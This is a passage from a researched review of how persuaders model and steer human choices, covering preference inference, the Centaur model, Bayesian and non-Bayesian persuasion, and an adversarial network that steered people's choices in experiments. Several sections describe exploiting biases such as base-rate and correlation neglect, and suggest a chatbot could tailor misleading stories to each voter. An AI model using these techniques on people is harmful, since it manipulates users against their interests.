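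People don't always give the same answer to the same question, which complicates any attempt to build a copy of a particular person. Suppose a company trains a language model on a customer's messages, then gives the customer and the model the same questionnaire. If she gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 80% of the time, no copy can be expected to match more than 80% of her answers. If she took the questionnaire twice, her two sets of answers would agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A copy that matched 70% of her answers would therefore predict them better than her own earlier answers would, but still miss things about her that a better model could predict. It might also fail completely on questions unlike those in the questionnaire, such as whether she would lend a stranger money.

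### When people learn of the prediction

A contrarian who is told he will order coffee can order tea instead, and he can defy any other forecast he hears. No forecast announced to him can be right, however good the model behind it. A forecaster who keeps his forecasts private could still be right every time.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for how a forecast will change a crowd's behaviour. Suppose people are less keen to attend a town meeting when they expect a large turnout, so that attendance is 90% minus half of the announced figure. If the council announces 80%, only 50% attend. If it announces 60%, then 60% attend and the forecast is correct. An accurate forecast exists whenever attendance changes smoothly with the announced figure. But to find it, the council has to know how people react to forecasts, and it can't learn that from meetings for which it made no forecast.

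Persuaders rarely tell people what they have predicted about them, but people may notice anyway. Someone who sees an advert for knee braces minutes after mentioning a sore knee may start to distrust the advertiser. If so, the advertiser's model is out of date, because it describes how that person behaved before becoming suspicious.

### What people want and how they go wrong

A persuader can observe what people do but not what they believe or want. Someone who leaves money in a poor savings account may think the account is good, may like having a branch nearby, or may never have got round to moving the money.

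Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can settle such questions. They split a person into two parts. A reward function scores how much the person wants each action in each situation. A planner turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They then suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer could work out the two parts.

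An observer could not work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone, because any set of wants can fit any behaviour, given some way of turning wants into actions. At least three absurd accounts fit perfectly. The person might want nothing and act entirely from fixed habits. They might want exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake. Or they might want the opposite of everything they do and fail every time.

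When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The absurd accounts are very short because they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable account needs extra detail, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite, because reversing both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely alters the program's length.

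Parts of this argument are not proven. It assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true account was the shortest. The claim that believable accounts are longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, between cultures, within them, and sometimes within one person who has just heard a new argument.

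A small example shows how the problem arises. A man takes cake instead of fruit on 80% of his visits to a canteen, where the cake is at the front of the counter. Let *g* be how much more he wants cake than fruit, *c* how consistently he acts on what he wants, and *b* the pull of whatever is at the front. A common formula for noisy choices is

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*cg* + *b*))

which gives 80% whenever *cg* + *b* is about 1.39. If the fruit is at the front instead, the pull works against the cake and *b* changes sign.

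| Possible explanation | *g* | *c* | *b* | Takes cake when it is at the front | Takes cake when it is at the back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake and usually acts on it | 1.39 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Wants cake half as much but is more consistent | 0.69 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Doesn't mind and tends to take what is at the front | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 20% |
| Wants fruit but is strongly drawn to the front | −1 | 1 | 2.39 | 80% | 3% |
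| Wants fruit and tends to pick what he wants less | −1.39 | −1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

Watching the man at the same counter for years would not tell us which of these explanations is right. Moving the cake to the back would help, but only if we assume that its position affects his mistakes and not his wants. He might prefer not to reach across the counter, in which case taking whatever is at the front is not a mistake. To rule out the last explanation, we also have to assume that people do not consistently work against their own wishes. We could ask him what he wants, but we would then have to assume that his answer is true.

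Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". People constantly make them about each other and often agree, so a friend can usually tell that you took the wrong coat by accident.

Looking inside the mind might also help show what a person wants and believes. In another of their examples, Alice has an excellent poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and take his confidence as a sign that he has an even better hand. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which explanation was right, if its labels meant what they appeared to mean, but nobody can yet read a human brain this way.

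The theorem assumes that a machine can already predict choices perfectly, so it does not limit how good prediction can be. A canteen that wants to sell cake only needs to know that putting it at the front works. The problem is greater for anyone who wants to help the man, or to decide whether the canteen has exploited a weakness in his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative adverts, see them buy the product, and conclude that they really like it.

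### Centaur

Centaur, published as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in 2025, is perhaps the most ambitious learner model. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on records of 60,092 people making about 10.7 million choices in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out every experiment in ordinary language so that one model could learn from all of them.

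Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments compared. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models (geometric averages, calculated from the published scores).

Centaur could also predict choices in some tasks that differed from those it was trained on. After training on a game about spaceships, it still predicted choices well when the story was about magic carpets. It did much better than a specialised model on a gambling task with three options, which its training data did not include. It was weaker on logic questions, where it gave people's actual answers a probability of only about 19%, though this was still better than the original Llama.

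In most of these tests, Centaur was given everything the person had done so far and had to predict only the next choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can overstate how well a model captures human behaviour. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the other one does. A model that always predicts the person's previous choice will be right on most rounds, because people switch only occasionally, but it would never switch machines if it played the game itself.

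When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play such a game, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never adapted. Llama was worse at predicting the next choice but switched in a more lifelike way. Both were compared with the behaviour of a standard learning model, not of real people. In a second game, people explore more with six choices left than with one, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do in the same game, but they compared overall rewards and exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often it chose the better option as the game went on. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

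Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions that participants received. On four tasks, they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". If Centaur used the instructions, it should have done badly without them and predicted only Js when given the false ones. It still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when it was given only the earlier choices.

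Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat or alternate their answers. It predicted better with the original instructions, so they had some effect. The patterns are real features of human behaviour, so using them is a legitimate way to predict it. But they are a poor guide to situations designed to mislead, where a single new sentence may change what everyone does.

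Jeffery Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur, an AI model of the human mind, differed considerably from people in its short-term memory and reaction times (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the basic limits on human thinking and so behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment, and that predicting behaviour successfully is not the same as explaining it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

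The objection about explanation matters much less to persuaders than to psychologists, because persuaders can use a prediction without knowing why it works. An imperfect simulation can also be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on participants simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with real people and found that they can carry over to humans.

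### Knowing which message works better

Machines may be able to influence people effectively without a full model of human thinking. A persuader has a limited number of things it can say or do, and it only has to identify which of them work better.

Suppose 12% of people donate after reading one version of a charity's appeal and 15% donate after reading another. If the charity sends each version to 2,000 randomly chosen people, the better version will get more donations over 99% of the time. The charity can then choose which version to use without knowing why people give. It still can't predict which individuals will donate, since its best guess about any one reader is that they will refuse. A model that predicted refusal for everyone who read the better appeal would be right 85% of the time but wouldn't help the charity choose between the two versions.

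A partial model can also lead to the wrong action, even when its predictions are good. Suppose a shop has always sent vouchers to its regular customers only, and the vouchers have no effect on whether anyone buys. Each month, 60% of the regular customers buy something, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained on these records will correctly predict that people with vouchers are six times as likely to buy. If the shop concludes that vouchers work and sends them to everybody, it will sell nothing extra. It could have found this out by sending vouchers to randomly chosen customers, as in the charity's test.

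Prediction errors matter more the further ahead a persuader has to plan. If a model predicts each of a target's next ten replies with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent, it has only an 11% chance of predicting all ten correctly. A chatbot can avoid much of this problem in conversation because it receives each real reply before it writes the next message. Its task is then closer to next-choice prediction, which Centaur does well. Centaur does badly at unaided simulation, which is closer to what a chatbot would need to plan how to change someone's mind over several months, through people and events it does not observe.

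The number of targets matters as well. Suppose a message raises support for a treaty by 10 points among 60% of people and lowers it by 5 points among the rest. The average effect is a gain of 4 points, so a campaign aimed at millions of voters can use the message without knowing who is in which group. A lobbyist who must win over one minister has a 40% chance of lowering that minister's support, unless he can find out beforehand how the minister is likely to react.

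## Persuading people whose attention and reasoning are limited

A lobbyist can know useful things about a minister without a full model of her mind. The minister may have ten minutes for each decision and no time for a 300-page report, and one frightening story may affect her more than a table of statistics. Most people have limits like these. Their mistakes are often regular enough for economists and psychologists to describe with a few numbers, and a persuader can use those numbers to plan.

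### Small models of human choice

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, attention, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon set out the idea in a 1955 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Economists usually assumed that people compare all their options and pick the best. Simon thought people lack the information and computing power to do this, and proposed that they instead accept an option that meets a standard they have set.

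Shortcuts of this kind can be sensible. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out resource-rational analysis in 2020, which assumes that people make the best use of limited mental resources by weighing better decisions against the effort of thinking. Suppose a tenant could view 50 flats, whose quality varies evenly from 0 to 100, and each viewing takes effort equivalent to 4 points of quality. The best of *n* randomly chosen flats scores 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average, so she should stop after four viewings, because the fourth adds 5 points and a fifth would add only 3.3. A letting agent who knows this can largely determine what she rents by choosing which four flats to show her, provided the tenant thinks the order is random.

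People also choose inconsistently. The softmax rule describes this by giving better options a higher probability without making the best one certain:

P(*i*) = e^(*c* × *v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*c* × *v*ⱼ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of option *i* to the person, *c* is how consistently they act on those values, and the sum covers all the options. If *c* is 0, they choose at random, and if *c* is very large, they nearly always take the option they value most. With two options, this is the same kind of formula as the one for the man choosing between cake and fruit.

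Suppose *c* is 1 and a saver values two accounts equally, so she picks each with 50% probability. An advert that adds 0.5 to the value of one account raises the probability that she picks it to 62%. If that account started 3 units behind, the same advert would raise the probability only from 4.7% to 7.6%. As in the margin model, persuasion of a given strength changes the probability most when the person values the options almost equally.

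Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, adds regular distortions to the values and probabilities themselves. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. They also give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, use a common formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p*:

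*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 0.6, people treat a 1% chance as if it were 5.8%, and a 90% chance as if it were 70%. If a gain of *x* dollars also feels like *x*^0.88, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 is as attractive as about $3.90 in cash, although it pays only $1 on average. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a person prefers an option with an average reward of 2.3 to one that averages 2.5. They wanted to use such errors to plan police patrols, so that opportunistic criminals would gain less than they expected.

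Models like these leave out nearly everything about a person, but they can do much of what a full model does when the choice is simple. In Peterson and colleagues' gambling experiments, a model of this kind predicted the majority's choice nearly as well as the best neural network. A persuader can estimate its two or three parameters from far fewer choices than a neural network needs, without having to settle Armstrong and Mindermann's question of whether a choice reflects a wish or a mistake. Small models may also improve larger ones. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) combines the two to imitate how people respond to a persuader.

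### A judge who makes no mistakes

A persuader can influence even someone who reasons perfectly, not only people whose reasoning is limited. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

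The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100 if an investigation reveals the whole truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions by deliberately choosing a less precise investigation. He could, for example, test for blood group instead of DNA, because a blood-group test matches every guilty defendant and also some innocent ones.

The best investigation for the prosecutor produces a match for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees a match, the probability of guilt is 30/60, or exactly 50%, so she convicts. She convicts 60 of every 100 defendants even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

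Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability after new evidence, requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the original 30%. They do, because she puts the probability of guilt at 50% for 60 defendants and at zero for the other 40. The prosecutor gains from how these beliefs are spread. Making the judge more certain that someone is innocent loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted that person anyway. Making her more than 50% sure of guilt would get him fewer convictions, because he would have to include fewer innocent people in the group she convicts.

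The prosecutor's conviction rate is therefore the share of guilty defendants divided by the probability of guilt at which the judge convicts, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. The investigation doesn't help the judge, who reaches 70 correct verdicts in 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everybody. But the evidence contains nothing false, and she can inspect how the prosecutor obtained it, so he persuades her without manipulating her.

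The prosecutor has to know the judge's starting belief and her threshold for convicting. The judge has to know how often the test matches innocent people, and to trust that the prosecutor reports every result. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) stresses that the 60% conviction rate depends on the prosecutor's ability to commit to the investigation in advance. If he could change the results, he would report a match every time, and a rational judge would ignore him. The law may require a prosecutor to report every result, but few advertisers have to publish unfavorable tests.

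### Judges who weigh evidence badly

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2022) extends this analysis to targets who update their beliefs incorrectly. Its method works when the target's belief depends in a fixed way on the belief Bayes' rule would give. The prosecutor finds the Bayesian probability of guilt at which this judge would convict, then designs his investigation to reach it.

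Consider first a judge who is slow to change her mind and moves only three quarters of the way from her original belief to the correct one. If the evidence really implies a probability of guilt *q*, she believes

0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × *q*

and convicts if this is at least 0.5. The true probability of guilt must therefore be at least 0.425/0.75, or 56.7%. Dividing 0.3 by 0.567 gives a conviction rate of about 53%. The prosecutor can include only 23 innocent people, because including 30 would leave the judge at 45% and she would acquit everyone.

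Another judge underweights how common guilt is, an error called base-rate neglect. The odds of guilt before the investigation are 3/7, or 0.43. A correct judge multiplies these odds by the strength of the evidence. This judge first gives them half their weight by raising them to the power 0.5, so she starts from odds of 0.65. If the test matches every guilty defendant and a fraction *f* of innocent ones, a match multiplies the odds by 1/*f*. She convicts when 0.65/*f* is at least 1, so the prosecutor can set *f* at 0.65. Of 100 defendants, the test then matches all 30 guilty ones and about 46 of the 70 innocent ones, and she convicts about 76%. A match makes her 50% sure of guilt, but the true probability is 40%.

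The table shows the best investigation for each kind of judge. The last judge gives the prior odds full weight but the evidence only half.

| Judge | True probability of guilt needed to convict | Innocent people convicted, per 100 defendants | All convictions, per 100 | Correct verdicts, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons perfectly | 50% | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Moves three quarters of the way | 57% | 23 | 53 | 77 |
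| Gives prior odds half their weight | 40% | 46 | 76 | 54 |
| Gives evidence half its weight | 70% | 13 | 43 | 87 |

Limits on reasoning can therefore hinder a persuader as well as help him. A judge who moved less than two sevenths of the way toward the belief the evidence supports would never convict, even with proof of guilt. Slow updating protects the judge from this prosecutor because he must bring her better evidence, so she reaches more correct verdicts than a perfect reasoner would. Base-rate neglect leaves the judge worse off than if she acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence. A prosecutor who designs his test around that error is manipulating her, even if every result he reports is true.

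De Clippel and Zhang find a similar benefit for customers when a firm lets them try its product and controls how much the trial reveals. A customer who is somewhat biased against the product may be better off on average than a rational one, because the firm has to stop recommending it to people it suits badly.

Stubbornness can also help a persuader. In another of De Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee called Abe gathers information for a manager who is considering a new venture. Abe wants to run it if it is likely to succeed. But if the manager becomes more than 80% confident, she will give the job to Bob, whose involvement raises both the possible profit and the possible loss. Abe must therefore keep a rational manager's confidence from rising above 80%. If she is slow to update, he can gather stronger evidence before she reaches that level, which makes him less likely to run a venture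 that fails and raises his expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.3. They prove that, for a large class of updating rules, no rule makes a target easier to persuade in every situation.

The 53% figure also assumes that the prosecutor presents his evidence only once. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) finds that a persuader can often gain by presenting evidence to a slow updater in stages, which never helps with a perfect reasoner. Suppose the first test proves that 47 of the 100 defendants are innocent. The slow judge still thinks each of them has a 7.5% chance of being guilty, since she moves only three quarters of the way from 30% to zero. If she takes this as her new starting point, a second test that matches all guilty people and 4.5% of innocent ones will persuade her to convict two of the 47, even though the first test proved them innocent. This raises the conviction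 rate from 53% to about 55%.

### What people do not take in

These judges read everything the prosecutor gives them. Economists also study "rationally inattentive" targets, who reason correctly about what they take in but choose how much to take in, because attention takes effort. De Clippel and Zhang discuss several models of such targets.

The perfect judge has no reason to read the prosecutor's original report if reading it takes any effort, because she gets 70 verdicts in 100 right whether she reads it or acquits everyone. Suppose the effort is as bad for her as five wrong verdicts in every 100 cases. The prosecutor then has to make the report useful enough to give her at least 75 correct verdicts, so it can lead her to convict only 25 innocent people. His conviction rate falls from 60% to 55%. An advertiser faces the same difficulty with people who skip adverts that never tell them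 anything useful.

A persuader with a simple message may lose very little when the target is too busy for a complicated one. De Clippel and Zhang describe a target who ignores any report with too many possible results. The prosecutor loses nothing with such a target, because his best test has only two results, match and no match.

People may also fail to notice that several pieces of evidence have the same source, which economists call correlation neglect. Suppose a test matches every guilty defendant and 90% of innocent ones. One match raises the probability of guilt only from 30% to 32%. But if the prosecutor submits nine reports of the same match and the judge treats them as nine separate tests, she will think the probability is about 52%, and she will convict the 93 of every 100 defendants who match. According to de Clippel and Zhang, the economists Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin proved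 that a persuader can get close to his ideal outcome when his target makes this mistake.

The nine reports work only if the judge doesn't see that they share a source. Real people sometimes notice this, particularly when the wording is identical. A persuader who can easily reword the same claim many times can make the shared source harder to notice, although people may also become suspicious of so much agreement.

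The judge may also have limited knowledge of the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, she knows exactly how often it matches innocent people. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies a judge who has to learn this from a sample of past cases, and finds that a finite sample size serves her best. With unlimited experience she would know the test perfectly, and the prosecutor leaves such a judge no better off than if she had acquitted everyone.

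### Explaining facts that people already know

*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who have no new evidence but offer an interpretation of facts the target already knows. The target compares the interpretations she has heard and adopts the one that makes those facts most probable.

Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor is deciding whether to fund his sixth. Before seeing this record, she thought every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the same rate applied to all five companies, her best estimate for the sixth is 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that he learned from his failures, so only the last three companies matter. Her estimate becomes 4/5, or 80%.

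In this example, the entrepreneur's chances of success never changed, but his story that they did fits the record better. With a single unknown success rate, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60, or 1.7%. With one unknown rate for the failures and another for the successes, it is 1/3 × 1/4, or 8.3%. The false story fits five times as well, so the investor accepts it. She makes an error familiar to statisticians by judging the story on how well it fits the facts, without allowing for its having been chosen after the facts were known.

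A persuader cannot make people believe anything this way. A story that makes the facts unsurprising usually gives people little reason to change their beliefs, so the persuader faces a trade-off between fitting the facts and changing beliefs. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of someone who sees a basketball player make one free throw. Nobody can convince her that this shows the player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time and players like James are extremely rare.

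More facts do not necessarily protect the target. A longer business record gives the entrepreneur more points at which to claim that everything changed. Random records, such as share prices, are especially easy to explain falsely, because the true explanation, that they are mostly chance, fits any particular pattern poorly. Competition between persuaders helps in one respect, because it favours stories that fit the facts very well and therefore change beliefs little, but it can also stop people from learning what the facts show.

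The theory assumes a rather helpless target, who can judge stories but cannot think of new ones. In the basic version, she also doesn't trust a story any less when its author stands to gain. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold if she applies a stricter standard to biased persuaders. Real investors can invent their own explanations, and experienced ones have probably heard the claim "I learned from my failures" before.

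The persuader, by contrast, needs to know a lot about the target: what she believed beforehand, how she would interpret the facts without help, and which stories she is willing to consider. These differ between people, so he does better if he can tell each person a different story in private. A politician giving a televised speech cannot do this, but a chatbot talking to each voter separately could, if it learned enough about them.

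A persuader may not even need to know which facts the target will see. The economist Chiara Aina studies persuaders who supply interpretations in advance. Suppose a saver thinks a fund has a 50% chance of being good. Its price is about to rise or fall purely by chance. A salesman tells her two stories. In one, good funds always rise at first, and bad funds do so only 10% of the time. In the other, good funds always fall at first because they buy while prices are low, and bad funds fall at first only 10% of the time.

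A price rise had a probability of 55% under the first story, compared with 50% in truth and 45% under the second story. So if the price rises, the saver adopts the first story and becomes 91% sure that the fund is good. If the price falls, she adopts the second story and becomes equally sure. Her confidence rises from 50% to 91% whatever the price does, which could never happen to someone who followed Bayes' rule. The trick depends on her not noticing that the salesman had a story ready for either outcome.

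### Persuaders who are limited themselves

People can sometimes benefit from the limits of whoever is trying to persuade them. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, study a speaker who wants a request granted and a listener who cannot check the speaker's claims. The listener announces the rules that an acceptable answer must satisfy. The speaker may lie, but finds it hard to invent a lie that satisfies all of them.

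Rules can reveal which answer will satisfy them. The hostess at a full bar in Tel Aviv told one man that he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside, and he promptly said that he was. Better rules would let honest people in without showing everyone else how to lie.

Glazer and Rubinstein tested the idea on people who had taken a course in game theory. Each person first answered three questions: whether they went to bed before or after midnight, whether they preferred cheesecake or chocolate cake, and whether they were born on an odd or even day of the month. They then saw six rules and had to answer the questions again without breaking any of them, as if entering a lottery whose organisers could not check whether the answers were true. Only two of the eight possible sets of answers satisfied all six rules.

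One rule required late sleepers who preferred cheesecake to have been born on an odd day. A late sleeper who preferred cheesecake and was born on an even day could therefore succeed by claiming an odd birthday. It was harder for late sleepers who preferred chocolate cake, because another rule required them to claim an odd birthday too, but doing so broke a further rule that required them to go to bed before midnight.

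| Person's true answers | People | Succeeded | Median time of those who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already acceptable | 104 | 80% | 125 seconds |
| One rule leads to acceptable answers | 180 | 54% | 157 seconds |
| The rules lead to a dead end | 261 | 36% | 317 seconds |

People's success depended heavily on their true answers, although all of them could have succeeded by checking the eight possible sets of answers. The listener can exploit speakers' limited reasoning only if she knows roughly how they search for a lie. Glazer and Rubinstein also assume that the speaker has little time and no access to expert advice. A short computer program could check all eight sets at once, so rules like these would give almost no protection against a speaker helped by a machine.

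A machine may still have difficulty with harder problems. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computing resources needed to produce a persuasive message as a factor in when and where persuasion takes place. This applies to both human and artificial persuaders, and one with more computing power can produce messages that others lack the resources to produce.

### When the persuader misjudges the target

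All the conviction rates so far are for a prosecutor who knows which kind of judge he faces. If he is wrong about the judge, he can lose every conviction. The next table shows how many of 100 defendants each judge would convict after each investigation.

| Investigation designed for | Judge who reasons perfectly | Judge who moves three quarters of the way | Judge who gives prior odds half their weight |
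|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Slow updater | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| Base-rate neglecter | 0 | 0 | 76 |

The most ambitious investigation gets 76 convictions from a judge who neglects base rates and none from the other two judges. If all three judges are equally likely, it averages only 25, while the investigation designed for the slow updater gets 53 from any of them. A prosecutor who doesn't know which judge he faces should therefore plan for the slow updater, even though he will get 23 fewer convictions if the judge neglects base rates.

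Robust persuasion means choosing a plan that works reasonably well even if the persuader is wrong about the target. De Clippel and Zhang consider a prosecutor who thinks the judge may slightly misjudge the probability of guilt in either direction. If her error could be as large as 5 percentage points, he should aim for a 55% true probability of guilt instead of 50%. His conviction rate falls from 60% to about 55%, but a small error by the judge no longer ruins his case.

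The persuader may also be unsure what the target believed beforehand. *Persuasion with unknown beliefs* (Kosterina, 2022) studies a persuader who plans for whichever starting belief would be worst for him. An investigation with two possible results is still enough, but he has to hedge against the different beliefs the target might have started with.

Past behaviour may not reveal the starting belief either. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty. Suppose a court has convicted 40% of them, and its judges convict whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The share of all defendants who were guilty could be 20%, if half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, or 70%, if all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were. The paper finds that the prosecutor should plan for the lowest rate that fits the record.

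A prosecutor might be wrong about the judge's values as well as her beliefs. The economist Matthew Robertson studies a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict. Even when her aversion is extreme, the prosecutor still benefits from persuasion, but only if he does not underestimate it. For example, if she required a 90% probability of guilt, he could still get 33 convictions in 100 cases, three more than by revealing the whole truth, but he would get none if he assumed that she required 80%.

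Robust plans still require some knowledge, such as the largest error the judge might make or the range of beliefs she might hold. Real people can fall outside any range a persuader assumes. They may also weigh evidence inconsistently. A judge might give too much weight to a vivid witness in the morning and too little to a dull statistical report in the afternoon, so a rule fitted to her morning cases would fail.

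A persuader who meets similar targets many times can learn from their responses. The prosecutor could start with a strict test and loosen it a little in each batch of cases until the judge began to acquit people with a match. He would lose a few cases but learn her threshold.

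## Steering simple choices with a learned model of behaviour

A prosecutor who only has to find one threshold can do it by trial and error. Learning a longer strategy, in which each step depends on how the target responded to the last one, may take hundreds of thousands of attempts, too many to run on real people. A persuader can instead run them on a computer model of people, then use the resulting strategy on real people.

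In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a learned model of behaviour to steer people's choices in three simple tasks. Their system made no arguments. It influenced people only by controlling which choices were rewarded, when a signal appeared or how much money it returned, depending on the task. The experiments are therefore a borderline case of persuasion, but they are a clear test of whether a machine can exploit the way people learn.

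### A network to practise on

In the main task, a person chooses 100 times between a square on the left of a screen and one on the right. A smiley face means the choice earned one cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. The person never finds out what the other square would have paid.

Dezfouli and colleagues started with records of 484 people who had played this game when nobody was trying to steer them. They used the records to train a learner model, in this case a recurrent neural network. Such a network keeps a short list of numbers that summarises the game so far. After every choice, it updates the list using the choice and its result, and the softmax rule turns the list into a probability for each square. Training reduces the loss

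L(Θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ)

where Θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and πₜⁿ(aₜⁿ) is the probability it gave to the choice that person *n* actually made on trial *t*. A choice that the network thought 80% likely adds 0.22 to the loss, and one it thought 20% likely adds 1.61, so the loss falls as the network gives higher probabilities to what people really did.

According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the network for this game had only ten recurrent units, and the networks for the other two tasks had eight and three. They kept the networks small partly because larger ones may guess badly in situations missing from the records.

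They then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. Before each choice, the adversary receives the learner model's internal summary, its predicted probabilities, the trial number and the number of rewards already used. It then puts a reward on both squares, on one of them or on neither. It scores a point whenever the learner model picks the square the researchers want to favour. Its training maximises its score over the whole game, so it can give up points now to gain more later.

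When a real person plays, that person makes the choices instead of the learner model. The model uses those choices to update its summary, and the adversary uses the summary to place the next rewards.

### Rewards that nobody sees

Dezfouli and colleagues required the adversary to place exactly 25 rewards on each square. If it could place rewards freely, it could reward one square every time and the other never, and the experiment would prove very little. Once a square has had 25 rewards, it gets no more. If ten of a square's rewards remain with ten trials left, it gets one on every remaining trial. The adversary also has to place each reward before the person chooses, and a person who chooses a square with a reward always receives it.

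The constraint has one large loophole. A reward on the square that the person does not choose counts toward the quota, but the person learns nothing from it.

Suppose a simple learner is choosing between squares A and B, and the adversary is steering it towards A. The learner keeps an estimate of each square's value, starting at 0. After each choice, it moves its estimate for the chosen square halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing. It picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−4(*A* − *B*))), where *A* and *B* are the two estimates. This is a version of Q-learning, a standard model of how people and animals learn from rewards. The game has four trials, and each square must carry two rewards. The table follows a learner that picks A every time, so its estimate for B stays at 0.

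| Trial | Estimate for A | Probability of picking A | Where the reward is | What the learner finds on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | A | Reward |
| 2 | 0.5 | 88% | B | Nothing |
| 3 | 0.25 | 73% | A | Reward |
| 4 | 0.625 | 92% | B | Nothing |

Each square has had two rewards, but the learner has seen both of A's and neither of B's. On a fifth trial, it would have a 78% chance of picking A.

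The plan often does worse than this because half of the time the learner starts with B and misses A's first reward. Averaged over every possible run, A gets 59% of the choices, compared with 50% if the rewards were placed at random. If the adversary can change its plan when the learner starts with B, it can move A's second reward forward to trial 2 and leave both of B's rewards until trials 3 and 4. This raises A's average share to 64%.

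The strategy against the human-trained network used the same loophole in more varied ways. In one simulated game, the adversary began by rewarding the favoured square on every turn. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. It rewarded the favoured square only occasionally, which saved rewards for later. When the player strayed, it rewarded the favoured square more often for a while to bring them back. Another simulated player tended to try the other square, find nothing and return at once. Against this player, the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after each visit, when the player was likely to have left.

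Dezfouli and colleagues then tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal numbers of rewards. That baseline comes from the symmetry of the game rather than a control group, but a preference for one side of the screen would have to be very strong to explain the 20-point gap.

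The adversary had done better against the learner model, which chose the favoured square 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the records may have differed from those in the test, and that the model may have made worse predictions once the adversary pushed it into situations that ordinary players rarely meet. They propose retraining the model on each new round of results, and conjecture that this will often lead to the intended behaviour.

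### Extra errors and early generosity

The second task tests self-control. People see 350 signals and must press the space bar for the common kind, which makes up 90% of them, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change the order of the signals but not the number of each kind. It received no information about the person playing, so it had to rely on what was true of players in general.

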